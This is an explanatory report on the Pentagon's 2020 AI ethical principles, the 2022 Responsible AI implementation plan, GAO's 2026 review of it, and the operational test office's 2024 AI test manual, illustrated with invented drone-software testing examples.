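# The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, its Responsible AI plan and the operational test office

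## What the 2020 principles require and who tests military AI

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has had five ethical principles for artificial intelligence since February 2020. They cover the AI that the department builds, buys and uses, from personnel software to weapons. Two of them bear directly on testing. "Reliable" concerns what testers should check in an AI system, and "traceable" concerns what they should be able to inspect as they do so.

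Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted the principles by memorandum on 21 February 2020, and the department announced them three days later. Esper was acting on the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a set of recommendations from October 2019. The Board is a committee of outside advisers, chaired at the time by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and it had spent 15 months consulting engineers, lawyers, retired generals and the public. The adopted text, as printed in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, comes to this:

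1. **Responsible.** Personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
2. **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
3. **Traceable.** The relevant people understand the technology and how it came about, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
4. **Reliable.** AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and its safety, security and effectiveness are subject to testing within those uses throughout its life.
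5. **Governable.** Engineers build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to shut off a deployed system that misbehaves.

In a May 2021 memorandum reaffirming the principles, the Department of Defense (2021) applied them to AI "of any scale", for business as well as for war. The department counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

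### "Reliable", clause by clause

Suppose the Army buys software that marks vehicles in video from a small drone. (The example and the numbers below are invented.) What would a tester have to do to satisfy the principle?

Testing depends on the principle's opening phrase, "explicit, well-defined uses". A tester can turn "marks trucks and tanks in daylight, over open ground, from below 500 metres" into a set of flights for the drone software, but "supports reconnaissance" is too vague to test. The tester needs a specific statement of use before starting, but the principle leaves open how precise it must be and who writes it. For some systems, it may be very hard to write. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board conceded that defining the domain of use "can be incredibly difficult" for some machine-learning systems, including ones that keep learning after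 deployment.

The principle also requires testing for safety, security and effectiveness. For the drone software, safety might mean that it doesn't mark a school bus as an army truck. Security would include whether an enemy can hide a tank from it by painting a pattern on the roof, and effectiveness is whether it helps the crew find vehicles. These readings are reasonable, but the principle contains no definitions and no pass mark. It is therefore unclear whether finding 90% of vehicles would be enough, or whether 70% would be if the crew finds only 50% unaided. The Board saw this gap, and one of its twelve recommendations was that the department's research and engineering chief look into benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with humans.

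The phrase "within those defined uses" limits the duty to test. A tester who has flown the software over open ground in daylight has done what the clause requires, even if a unit later uses it in a city at night. The sensible reading is that the city is a new use, which somebody must define and test before the unit goes, but the principle contains no procedure for noticing that a use has changed. The Board worried about this problem, which it called "off-label" use, and suggested keeping records of who uses a system and for what purpose.

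The last clause, "across their entire life-cycles", is the most demanding. An ordinary weapon can stay much the same for years after passing its tests, but the drone software may get new training images every month, and each retraining makes it in important respects a different model. Even without retraining, its targets can change, for example if the enemy buys different trucks. The Board thought that checks on continually learning systems would have to run on board, during operation. It also warned that adding new data to existing models without automatic checks could cause errors to accumulate across applications. All of this is expensive, and the principle includes no schedule for retesting and no event, such as a retraining, that would trigger it.

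The Board said the amount of testing should depend on the stakes, with a great deal required where lives are at risk and perhaps no assurance at all where nobody's life, well-being or property is. That seems right, but the adopted principle does not include this distinction.

The adopted text makes the safety, security and effectiveness of AI "subject to testing", but it doesn't say who does the testing or what happens if a system fails. A rule about testing would normally specify both. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the department's central AI organisation at the time. *If It's Not Ethical, They Won’t Field It* (2020) reported that he promised at the launch that the department would not field an algorithm until convinced that it met the department's standard and was safe and ethical to use. His promise was much stronger than the adopted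 text, which doesn't bar the department from fielding a system that has failed its tests or has never been tested.

The department was considering contract language that would ask companies how they planned to follow the principles. Shanahan called that language "non-obligatory" and said, "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020). More than six years later, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials themselves said the department's AI projects don't always closely follow its guidelines.

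### "Traceable" and what a tester can inspect

A tester who sees only the drone software's output can count hits and misses. The traceable principle is useful because testers need to know how the developers made the software to work out why it misses or where it will miss next.

The traceability principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers made it and how to operate it. It does not list the relevant personnel. Operators and commanders surely count, and it would be odd to exclude testers, who judge whether the system works, but testers would have to argue for their inclusion. "Appropriate" is equally vague. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that assessed the state of AI testing for the Board, expected that the department's test teams would not match model developers' expertise and would need tools to help them understand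 how the models behave.

The material to inspect is more concrete and consists of "transparent and auditable" methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation. "Transparent" presumably means that the tester can see the record, and "auditable" that someone other than the developer can check it. For the drone software, the methodologies would include how people labelled the images and how the developer chose between versions of the model. On data sources, the Board pointed to "datasheets for datasets", a practice from commercial AI in which the makers of a dataset record how they collected it, over what period and from what population, how they cleaned and labelled it, and what it is suitable for. Such a datasheet is very useful to a tester. If it shows that every training image dates from July, the tester can start with a flight over snow. If it shows that the test images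 were already in the training set, the tester can discard the result.

Traceability still applies after deployment. The Board suggested periodically testing a fielded system with hypothetical cases to look for bias, brittleness, and growing differences between its training and operating conditions. The results would form a history of the system's performance. The Board also suggested reviews after missions, but noted that small systems at the front may not have room to store the data these reviews need.

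This principle also has a gap, since it describes the records that should exist but not who may demand them. If a contractor regards its training data as a trade secret, a tester would need a contract clause or another rule to get access.

### From the Board's wording to the department's

The department edited the Board's text before adopting it. Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers making the language suitable for the department, and maintained that the "spirit and intent" had survived, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*. The edits matter more for testing than his account suggests.

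| Principle | Point | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Force | "should" | "will" |
| Reliable | Scope | "domain of use" | "uses" |
| Reliable | Properties | safety, security, robustness | safety, security, effectiveness |
| Reliable | Duty | "tested and assured" | "subject to testing and assurance" |
| Traceable | What must measure up | the "AI engineering discipline" | the "AI capabilities" |
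| Traceable | Who must understand | "technical experts" | "relevant personnel" |

The most important change is that the adopted principles replaced the Board's "robustness" with "effectiveness". Robust software keeps working in unusual conditions, and the Board wanted tests to ensure that anomalous inputs "do not drastically change the behavior of the system". Effective software does its job, but possibly only in some conditions, as when a detector is excellent in clear air and useless in fog. The Board's wording would let a tester fly the detector in fog just to see what happened. Under the adopted wording, the tester must first show that fog falls within the defined use or that failing in fog is a safety or security problem, though this will often be easy.

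Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" also added a requirement, because software can be safe, secure and robust without being useful. Federal law already required operational testers to judge the effectiveness of weapons of every kind, so the new word fits their work better than the old one did.

The change from "tested and assured" to "subject to testing and assurance" seems to weaken the requirement, because a system can be subject to testing without ever being tested. Replacing "should" with "will" strengthens the wording by turning a goal into a commitment. "Uses" may also be looser than "domain of use", because a domain naturally includes terrain, weather and enemy, while a use can be just a task, though this difference may not be significant.

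The department's version of the traceability principle is better for testers than the Board's. The Board set a standard for a whole engineering discipline, which no single programme could fail. The adopted principle applies to the capabilities themselves, so a tester can check whether the people around a particular system understand it and whether the records exist. It also covers more people than the Board's "technical experts", a change Shanahan rightly emphasised, because that term might well have excluded the soldier operating the system.

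Two edits to the other principles affect testing less. The Board wanted people to remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the department dropped that word. The Board also asked for "human or automated" means of disengaging a system that misbehaves. The department kept the ability to disengage but cut the reference to humans, so the wording alone does not require testers to check that a person can disengage the system.

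### Who does the testing

Military testers split their work into two kinds, and the drone software shows why they need both.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system, to catch faults early and check whether the system meets its technical specification. Suppose the contract requires the software to find 90% of vehicles and to raise false alarms on no more than 5% of empty frames. The engineers run it on 10,000 labelled frames, half of them with a vehicle. It finds 4,500 of the 5,000 vehicles and flags 250 of the 5,000 empty frames. The software meets the specification, and about 95% of its alerts are correct.

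Operational testing has an ordinary unit use the same software under realistic conditions to see whether it works for the mission. There is dust, somebody is jamming the radio link, and the analyst is ten hours into a shift. Vehicles are also rare. If one frame in 100 contains a vehicle, then in 10,000 frames the software, performing as it did before, finds 90 of 100 vehicles and flags 495 of the 9,900 empty frames, so only about 15% of its alerts are correct. An analyst who gets five or six false alarms for every correct alert may well stop looking at them, which would make the software useless even though it still meets its specification.

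MITRE expected that testing an AI model from data collection through to sustainment would blur the line between the two kinds of testing. The department also cannot simply copy companies that routinely try new models on live users, because doing that with soldiers would expose them to needless risk.

Contractors and programme offices (the teams that manage the purchase of a system) do much of the developmental testing. A developmental test office under the department's research and engineering chief sets the policy for it. The chief also oversees the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after test ranges and pays for new test technology.

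Each service has an operational test agency that conducts its operational tests: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. These agencies are separate from the programme offices, but they are still part of the services that want the equipment.

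The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, the operational test office) sits above them. Congress created it in 1983 so that someone outside the services would judge whether their weapons worked. The President nominates the director, the Senate confirms the nomination, and the director reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. The office mostly oversees tests that the agencies run, and it has legal powers over the larger programmes. It doesn't build or buy weapons, so it has no product of its own to defend.

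The AI office, by contrast, has both promoted AI and overseen its responsible use. The JAIC's mandate was to speed up the adoption of AI, and it launched its own AI projects and invested in test tools. In 2022 the department folded it into the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which took on AI policy and oversight of Responsible AI, the department's name for putting the principles into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the oversight side had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. The CDAO has since become the Super Intelligence Office (SIO) in a rebranding ordered by President Trump, which *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) covered in November 2026.

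The principles give the operational test office no task. In its announcement, the Department of Defense named only the JAIC to carry them out, as the "focal point" for coordination. None of the Defense Innovation Board's twelve recommendations mentions the operational test office. The board wanted the developmental test office to lead on better methods for testing AI and the JAIC to assess whether the department was following the principles. In the 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense gave the operational test office a seat on a Responsible AI working council, as one of sixteen entries on the list of members. The council's job was to draft the plan that became the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022.

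In October 2023, the operational test office's chief AI officer nevertheless told the testing community that it was important to demonstrate that AI-enabled systems are traceable, reliable and consistent with the other principles (Alexander, 2023, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). Alexander also warned that the services might field such systems before testers had worked out what counts as an adequate test.

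## How the 2022 plan divided the testing work

The principles did not specify who should test military AI or how. The Department of Defense tried to settle this in two steps. In May 2021 it set six broad aims for Responsible AI, and in June 2022 the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway) broke those aims into 64 tasks and named offices to carry them out. By April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks.

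### From six tenets to 64 tasks

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the May 2021 memorandum that reaffirmed the principles and set six "foundational tenets": governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a Responsible AI "ecosystem" (work with allies, universities and companies), and the AI workforce.

Most of the testing work comes under the plan's warfighter trust tenet. The reasoning seems to be that soldiers should rely on AI only if they have good reason to, and that training and testing can give them that reason. Under this tenet, the Department of Defense called for a test framework that would combine real-time monitoring, "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback.

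For the invented drone software, monitoring would mean tracking its errors on real missions. A confidence metric is the software's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Testers can check that estimate by measuring whether about 90% of the frames it marks with 90% confidence contain a vehicle. User feedback would come from the analysts who see its mistakes. Monitoring and feedback continue after deployment, so this tenet named some of the work required by the principle that testing should last for a system's whole life.

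Hicks assigned the plan to the Responsible AI working council, whose members were colonels, Navy captains and civilians of similar rank. They had 90 days for a first version and 150 for a final one, due on 23 October 2021. The department published the plan eight months after that date. Hicks had also asked for timelines, but the Pathway sets deadlines for few of its tasks.

The Pathway calls each task a "line of effort". The first digit of a task's number identifies its tenet, so 2.1.1 falls under warfighter trust. Each task has at least one office of primary responsibility, the Pentagon's usual term for the office that must complete the work and is accountable for it. Other offices may have a consulting role, in which they comment but don't decide.

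The Pathway improved matters by naming offices. Three months before it came out, in March 2022, GAO had found that the department had not clearly defined the AI roles of its components (the services, defence agencies and other large parts of the department). Under the Pathway, as GAO described it in October 2026, the AI office supplies guidance and policy, and the components carry out the work and have to find the people and resources for it themselves.

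### The testing tasks

These are the lines of effort that matter most for testing, with the part that the operational test office plays in each:

| Line of effort | Product | Operational test office's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.5 | Staffing of oversight bodies | One of four responsible offices |
| 2.1.1 | Test framework that turns the principles into "testable conjectures" | Consulted |
| 2.1.2 | Test toolkit | Consulted |
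| 2.1.3 | Test range and tools | None |
| 2.1.4 | Use of test plan templates | Consulted |
| 3.1.1 | Contract clauses for independent government testing | None |
| 4.2.2 and 4.2.3 | Testable requirements | Consulted on 4.2.3 only |

Item 2.1.1 is the most important. A testable conjecture is a statement that a test could show to be false, such as "in daylight, over open ground, from below 500 metres, this software finds more than 90% of vehicles" or "crews find more vehicles with this software than without it". "This software is reliable" doesn't qualify. The principles contain no testable conjectures.

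A good conjecture is of little use unless the tester also decides how much evidence is enough. Suppose the drone software finds 93 of 100 vehicles in a trial. This is weak evidence that it finds more than 90% in general, because software that finds only 90% would do at least that well by luck in about one trial in five. If it finds 930 of 1,000, luck is an unlikely explanation, because 90% software would reach that score in well under 1% of trials. The 1,000 vehicles also have to be reasonably different from one another, since a thousand frames of the same parked truck would prove almost nothing, so the larger trial could require a lot of flying.

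Some principles are easier to turn into testable claims than others. For "traceable", a tester could check whether the developer can show where every training image came from. "Responsible" is much harder because it concerns people's judgment, and it's not obvious what result would show that a commander had failed to exercise "appropriate" care.

The framework and the toolkit are the kind of central product that the Pathway assigns to the AI office. A shared toolkit makes sense because every programme that tests an image detector needs to count misses and false alarms, and there is no reason for each to write its own software for this. The case for a shared range is stronger, because testing the drone software against jamming and decoys takes land, equipment and permission to jam, which a small programme is unlikely to have.

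Line of effort 2.1.4 covers the use of test plan templates. A template can make people settle questions they would otherwise put off. For example, if it has a space for the conditions in which nobody has tried the software, somebody has to write "snow" or "cities" there, and a commander can read it.

The contract clauses in 3.1.1 deal with the more basic problem of whether the government has the right to test what it buys. Without a clause for independent government testing, the company that sold the Army the drone software could hand over its own results and refuse to let anyone run the model on other images. The clause has to be in the contract before both sides sign, because a company has little reason to grant the right for free afterwards. To serve the traceable principle, the clause would also have to cover access to the training data.

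The last two tasks, 4.2.2 and 4.2.3, concern requirements, which state what a system must be able to do. Hicks wanted Responsible AI built into these, including those sent to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military body that approves requirements shared between services. If a requirement uses a phrase as vague as "support reconnaissance", the contract will probably use it too, and the testers will have to invent a standard and defend it against a company that never agreed to it.

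A programme reaches these tasks in roughly the reverse of their numerical order. Somebody writes the requirement, then a contracting officer writes the contract, and testers start work last. A good toolkit therefore can't undo the damage caused by delays in the requirements and contracting work.

### Should the operational test office have led more of it?

The operational test office, the department's independent tester, has a small role in leading the plan's tasks. The only task for which it has primary responsibility is 1.1.5, which is about staffing, and it shares that responsibility with three other offices.

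There is a decent case for the arrangement. The AI office could develop tools once for everyone, and the services know their own systems and missions far better than any central office. The operational test office's value also lies in its independence. If it had built the test toolkit or helped a programme write its requirements, it would later judge systems partly on its own work, and would have some reason to overlook a type of failure the toolkit missed. As a consulted office, it could still tell the AI office that a draft framework would not work in the field.

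The independence argument doesn't apply to every task, though. A test office can help write tests without losing its independence, and 2.1.1 is closer to writing tests than to being tested. The operational test office could have led on the conjectures for operational testing while the AI office led on those for models. The operational test office also has no part in 3.1.1, which is strange because operational testers are among the people who most need the right to test a contractor's model.

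The larger weakness is that when four offices share primary responsibility for a task, each can reasonably wait for the other three. The components also had to pay for their share out of their own resources, and a service short of money tends to put off a task with no deadline. The working council was the obvious place to sort out such problems, but a colonel on a council can't usually commit a service's budget.

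The test tasks also depended on each other, but no single office was in charge of all of them. The drone programme, for example, could fail because its requirement was vague, its contract gave testers no access and the shared tools arrived a year late. The requirements staff, the contracting officer and the AI office could then each correctly say that the other two problems would have put the programme in trouble anyway.

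### What the AI office delivered

Components appointed Responsible AI leads early on, one of the first tasks to be completed, officials told GAO. In CDAO's *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, an interview from December 2022, the head of the AI office's Responsible AI team said the team was working on the acquisition tasks with Tradewind, the office's contracting initiative. The team was also using a software tool called GameChanger to collect data for an inventory of the department's AI. Testers need the inventory to know which systems to plan tests for. It was still imperfect in 2026, when officials said that the true number of AI uses was probably higher than the 378 reported, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

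The main products for testers came in May 2024, nearly two years after the Pathway, when CDAO (2024) announced four test frameworks:

- **Models:** the AI model itself, including the integrity of its data, bias, resilience and "drift", the change in performance that can follow when operating conditions move away from the training data.
- **Human systems integration:** how people work with the AI, including how far they trust it and how much mental effort it demands.
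- **Systems integration:** whether the AI works, securely, with the equipment around it.
- **Operations:** whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable in realistic conditions. "Suitable" means roughly that a unit can keep it working in the field, and "survivable" that it can withstand attack.

The division is sensible because a tester using only the first framework would not notice that an analyst was ignoring the model's alerts. The attention to resilience also restores some of the "robustness" that the department had cut from the "reliable" principle.

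These frameworks seem to deliver only part of what 2.1.1 called for. The AI office described them as a "first step" and said that guidebooks and codebooks would follow. On its web page of test resources, *Pathway to AI Readiness*, the office presents each framework as "what to consider" in a test strategy. A tester can consider drift and then decide to do nothing about it. A testable conjecture would be harder to ignore, for example that the software's detection rate will fall by no more than five percentage points in its first six months of use.

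The AI office's operational framework also covered operational testing, the operational test office's own subject. In December 2024, the operational test office issued its own rules in the AI test manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The developmental testers followed in February 2025 with a guidebook, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). The guidebook has a section on the AI office's frameworks, so these are not simply competing systems, but a programme manager now has to reconcile guidance from three offices.

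The AI office lists a programme called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which provides software for testing models and making the results reproducible and traceable. It looks like the closest match to the toolkit in 2.1.2.

The better-known Responsible AI Toolkit, from 2023, has a different purpose. It gathers resources for tasks such as finding useful datasets and flagging bias, and helps developers prove to their leaders that a system is responsible, according to FedTech's *Building Responsible AI for Agencies* (2025). The AI office (CDAO) later added a toolkit for generative AI, which produces text or images. Its *Responsible AI* page offers both toolkits as resources for ethical development throughout a product's life.

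Toolkits like these are useful, particularly for a small team with no AI specialist. But they mostly help developers assess their own work, and even a careful, honest developer can miss a fault that an outside tester with new data would quickly find. On the same page, the AI office states that it does not develop or deploy AI that is inconsistent with the principles. A toolkit can't establish that for the whole department, and GAO's evidence suggests that practice in the components is less consistent.

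### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO worked on its review from September 2024 to October 2026 at the request of a Senate committee. It interviewed officials and surveyed ten components: the five armed services within the department, three agencies and two commands (Special Operations Command and Cyber Command). Each component answered questions about one use of AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025.

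Several answers bear on the Pathway's testing tasks. For four of the ten systems, respondents said no requirement matched the Responsible AI tenets, EconoTimes reported. The Pathway's requirements tasks should have fixed that problem. Seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and the other three didn't know. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks.

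According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a Marine Corps survey respondent said that the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. Good contract clauses might have prevented this, though the survey answers alone don't show what the contracts said.

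The results on governance were better. Nine of the ten components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. The difference isn't surprising, since it is easier to set up a committee than to write a testable requirement.

GAO's survey shows that these gaps existed in some large components three years after the Pathway, but it is weak evidence about the department as a whole. It covered ten of the 378 reported systems, under 3%, and GAO warned that the results do not generalise, so they don't show that 40% of Pentagon AI lacks requirements that match the tenets. The respondents were also describing their own programmes, and the survey did not test whether the systems worked.

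The AI office's own records listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort (45%) as incomplete in April 2026, nearly four years after publication. This count gives appointing a Responsible AI lead the same weight as building a test range, and it doesn't separate testing tasks from the rest. It is still a poor result for a plan that Hicks commissioned to "accelerate" Responsible AI.

GAO found that the working council, which was supposed to coordinate responsible AI work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials at the AI office blamed other priorities, including work on the office's generative AI toolkit. Officials from four components said they had run into problems in those months that collaboration would have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built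 its own oversight structure. The council has met again since, but it has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often they should meet, and GAO thought it could lapse again.

Oliverio reported that the AI office was also short of staff, with only three of its ten Responsible AI posts filled. A 2023 memorandum had authorised the posts, including one for an AI ethicist, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the office's restructuring.

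Before that restructuring, in August 2025, the department moved the AI office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office's head had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The move might help with testing, because the same under secretary also oversees the developmental test office and the Test Resource Management Center and could order all three to agree on tools. But it also put the AI office one level further from the only officials who can settle a dispute between the services, the acquisition staff and the operational test office. That probably matters more, because the plan depends on so many organisations.

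GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. Both are worth doing, but neither would set a date for the 29 unfinished tasks or reduce the number of offices that share them. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce were still open in May 2026, and GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

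## How the operational test office turned the principles into test rules

The operational test office led almost none of the Pathway's tasks, but it later wrote the principles into its own test rules. This took two and a half years, from a strategy in June 2022 to the AI test manual of December 2024. The manual gives testers a good procedure for checking whether an image classifier or a similar system is reliable, and a reasonable one for checking whether it is traceable. It sets no pass mark for either, and it doesn't apply to generative AI.

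### From strategy to manual

The 2022 strategy covered military testing in general, and one of its five parts was about systems that change over time, including AI. In an April 2023 plan for carrying out the strategy, DOT&E (2023) aligned it with the Pathway and stressed the need to keep evaluating the "operational and ethical performance" of AI. The term "ethical performance" suited a test office because it implied that testers could measure ethics.

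The plan required testing to demonstrate "with confidence" that AI-based systems met all five principles and were also "ethical". The office did not yet know how to do this. It still needed research on how to turn the principles into verifiable requirements, which is nearly the same problem as the Pathway's testable conjectures. It also promised a manual on testing AI, with a draft in fiscal year 2023 and finished guidance, tried out on an AI programme, in fiscal year 2024.

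In its account of fiscal year 2024, DOT&E reported that it had finalised the policy for publication and held a workshop on soldiers' trust in AI and on metrics for Responsible AI. It didn't mention a trial of the manual on a real programme.

The new rules took effect on 9 December 2024. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, they consist of an instruction and five manuals, all signed by Douglas Schmidt, then the director. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general rules for operational testing of all kinds of systems. It requires test planning to start alongside the acquisition strategy, early enough for testers to influence requirements and contracts. One of the five manuals adds the rules specific to AI.

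### Where the principles enter the manual

The principles first come up in planning. Every programme needs a test master plan, which sets out its tests, test resources and measures. For an AI-enabled system, the plan must "document and demonstrate alignment" with the five principles in the context of the mission.

The five principles come up again when the operational test agencies decide whether the system is effective and suitable, because the Department of Defense requires an evaluation of the principles to inform that decision. This requirement is the more important one, because a programme manager who would ignore an ethics checklist has good reason to worry about a finding of "not effective".

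"Inform" is a weak word. A tester could find that the drone software's training records are poorly kept and still call the software effective because it finds the trucks. Under the 2023 plan, testing was meant to demonstrate that systems have these qualities, so the manual sets a somewhat weaker requirement. That was probably sensible, because nobody had worked out how to demonstrate that a system is "responsible".

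The manual refers testers to the AI office's Responsible AI Toolkit for the specifics of the principles. It also leaves the AI office to set policy on how requirements can show adherence to the principles. There is a case for having one set of definitions for the whole department, but this arrangement leaves independent testers relying on a toolkit built mainly for developers, from an office with most of its Responsible AI posts empty.

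The manual's glossary repeats the 2020 definition of "reliable" and adds that reliable AI produces consistent and accurate outputs, withstands errors and recovers quickly from interruptions. This restores much of the "robustness" that the department cut from the principle in 2020. The definition of "traceable" is almost unchanged from 2020.

### Four kinds of data

The strongest part of the manual concerns data. It distinguishes four datasets:

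| Dataset | Who uses it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Teach the model |
| Validation | Developers | Check how well the model is learning and tune its settings |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measure what the finished model can and can't do |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judge performance in operational conditions |

The first three datasets can all come from the same population of images. If the drone software's developers took every image on the same July flights, the software could score well on all three and still be useless over snow.

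The independent test dataset is meant to catch this. It shares no images with the other three, and the developers never receive it. It has to represent real operations, allow for faulty inputs, and mix familiar examples with new ones, and it should grow over time. The operational test agency looks after the data with a "trusted agent" that the programme manager and the testers set up together.

One loophole is that the independent dataset can be entirely synthetic. Simulated snow may be much more uniform than real snow, so software that copes with it may fail in real snow. Test plans must at least identify which data are real and which are synthetic, so readers can see how much the result depends on simulation.

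The test master plan must also contain data cards and model cards. A data card records a dataset's origins, like the datasheets the Defense Innovation Board recommended in 2019. A model card describes a trained model's intended use, its limits and its measured performance in various conditions.

Cards depend on the people who fill them in, so testers also need to see the underlying material. The 2020 principles did not settle who could demand it. The manual requires the programme manager to ensure that testers have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The Department of Defense also wants testers to help shape contract terms on access to the trained model and the methods used to train it. This closes much of the gap, but the duty falls on the programme manager, not the company, so the manual can't give the government a right to data that the contract doesn't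 provide.

### Testing the model, the system and the crew

Testers may examine the AI model alone, which helps them find faults cheaply and check whether training it twice on the same data has produced two models that behave differently, as can happen. They must test the model inside the full system. The full-system tests are rightly the compulsory ones, because soldiers use the whole system. For example, engineers might compress the drone software to fit the small computer on board, and the compressed version might miss vehicles that the original found.

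The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall as measures to include. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the system finds. A tester needs more than one of these measures. In the earlier example with rare vehicles, the drone software was about 95% accurate, but its precision was only about 15%.

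Testers also have to study the system's users. The manual's measures include ease of use, response time, whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. For the drone crew, a tester might feed the system a series of foggy images and time how long the analyst takes to stop trusting the marks on the screen.

Live fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive an enemy and destroy its targets, must include several kinds of deliberate attack on AI. One is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. Another is evasion, such as the painted tank roof. Attackers may also query a system to get information out of it.

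### Testing after fielding

The "reliable" principle has no triggers for retesting, but the manual requires programmes to choose them. The programme manager must set criteria for further operational testing after fielding, and the test master plan must include a way to monitor changes in the design or the environment. Test plans must state when, how and how often the developers retrain the model. Testers must also help programmes detect data drift in good time.

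All this is a big improvement on the principle alone, but the manual sets no minimum trigger for retesting. A cautious manager could order a new test after every retraining, while one short of money could wait for accuracy to fall 20 points, and both would have set criteria.

The steps serve the two principles as follows:

| Step | Mainly serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent test dataset | Reliable | Measures performance on realistic data new to the model |
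| Data cards, model cards and access to training data | Traceable | Let testers inspect how developers made the model |
| Tests of the model and the full system | Reliable | Check safety, security and effectiveness |
| Measures of the crew's work | Both | Check whether the crew succeeds and understands the system |
| Attacks on the AI | Reliable | Check security |
| Records of data and model versions | Traceable | Show what changed between tests |
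| Monitoring for drift | Reliable | Extends checks over the system's life |

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The Army buys an image classifier that names the type of vehicle in a scene and must be right 85% of the time. Testers run it on an independent test dataset of 400 scenes, of which 300 show familiar terrain and 100 show new terrain.

| Scenes | Correct | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
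|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 285 of 300 | 95% | 91.9% to 96.9% |
| New terrain | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60.4% to 78.1% |
| All | 355 of 400 | 88.75% | 85.3% to 91.5% |

The Wilson interval, a standard way to allow for luck in a score like this, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, assuming the scenes are independent. The pooled score passes because even the bottom of its range is just above 85%. On new terrain the classifier clearly fails, because the top of the range is about seven points too low.

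The pooled score also depends heavily on the testers' choice of scenes. They used new terrain for a quarter of them. If they had used it for half, with the same performance on each kind of terrain, the system would have scored 82.5% and failed. The score would equal the pass mark at 40% new terrain. The 88.75% figure therefore means little unless the mix of scenes resembles what the unit will meet, which is why the manual suggests measuring how closely a test dataset matches the operating environment.

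Under the principle, whether the classifier is reliable depends on its defined use. If the Army defined the use as familiar terrain only, the relevant score is 95% and the classifier passes comfortably. If it has to work in each kind of terrain, it fails. If the requirement is an average over a whole deployment, somebody has to estimate how much of the deployment will take place in new terrain.

A programme manager with a failing score would be tempted to choose the narrow definition after the test. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98 makes that harder by requiring operational tests to cover the full range of natural environments, including relevant extremes. The test scenarios must come from sources such as the concept of operations, which describes how the military intends to use the system. If that document includes operations in the new terrain, the testers should count that terrain.

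Traceability helps to explain the failure. If the data card shows that the training data contained no terrain of the new kind, that gap is the likely cause, and the Army can either pay for more training images or keep the classifier out of such places. If the card shows thousands of images of that terrain, the cause is something else, perhaps bad labels, and more data of the same sort may not fix it. If the card doesn't record terrain at all, the programme has a traceability problem even if the classifier scores 95% everywhere.

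The testers can tell the developers that the classifier does badly on new terrain, but if they give the developers the 100 test scenes to train on, they will need 100 different scenes for the next test.

### Autonomous weapons

The manual also draws on Directive 3000.09, the department's January 2023 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The manual cites it as one source of the test director's authority to approve departures from the test rules for systems on the oversight list. Where the directive applies, the operational test plan must satisfy it.

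The drone software would probably fall outside the directive while it only marks vehicles for an analyst. If the Army connected it to a munition that attacked whatever it marked, the directive would apply, and the testers would have to meet the directive's requirements as well as the manual's rules on data and people.

### What the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature.

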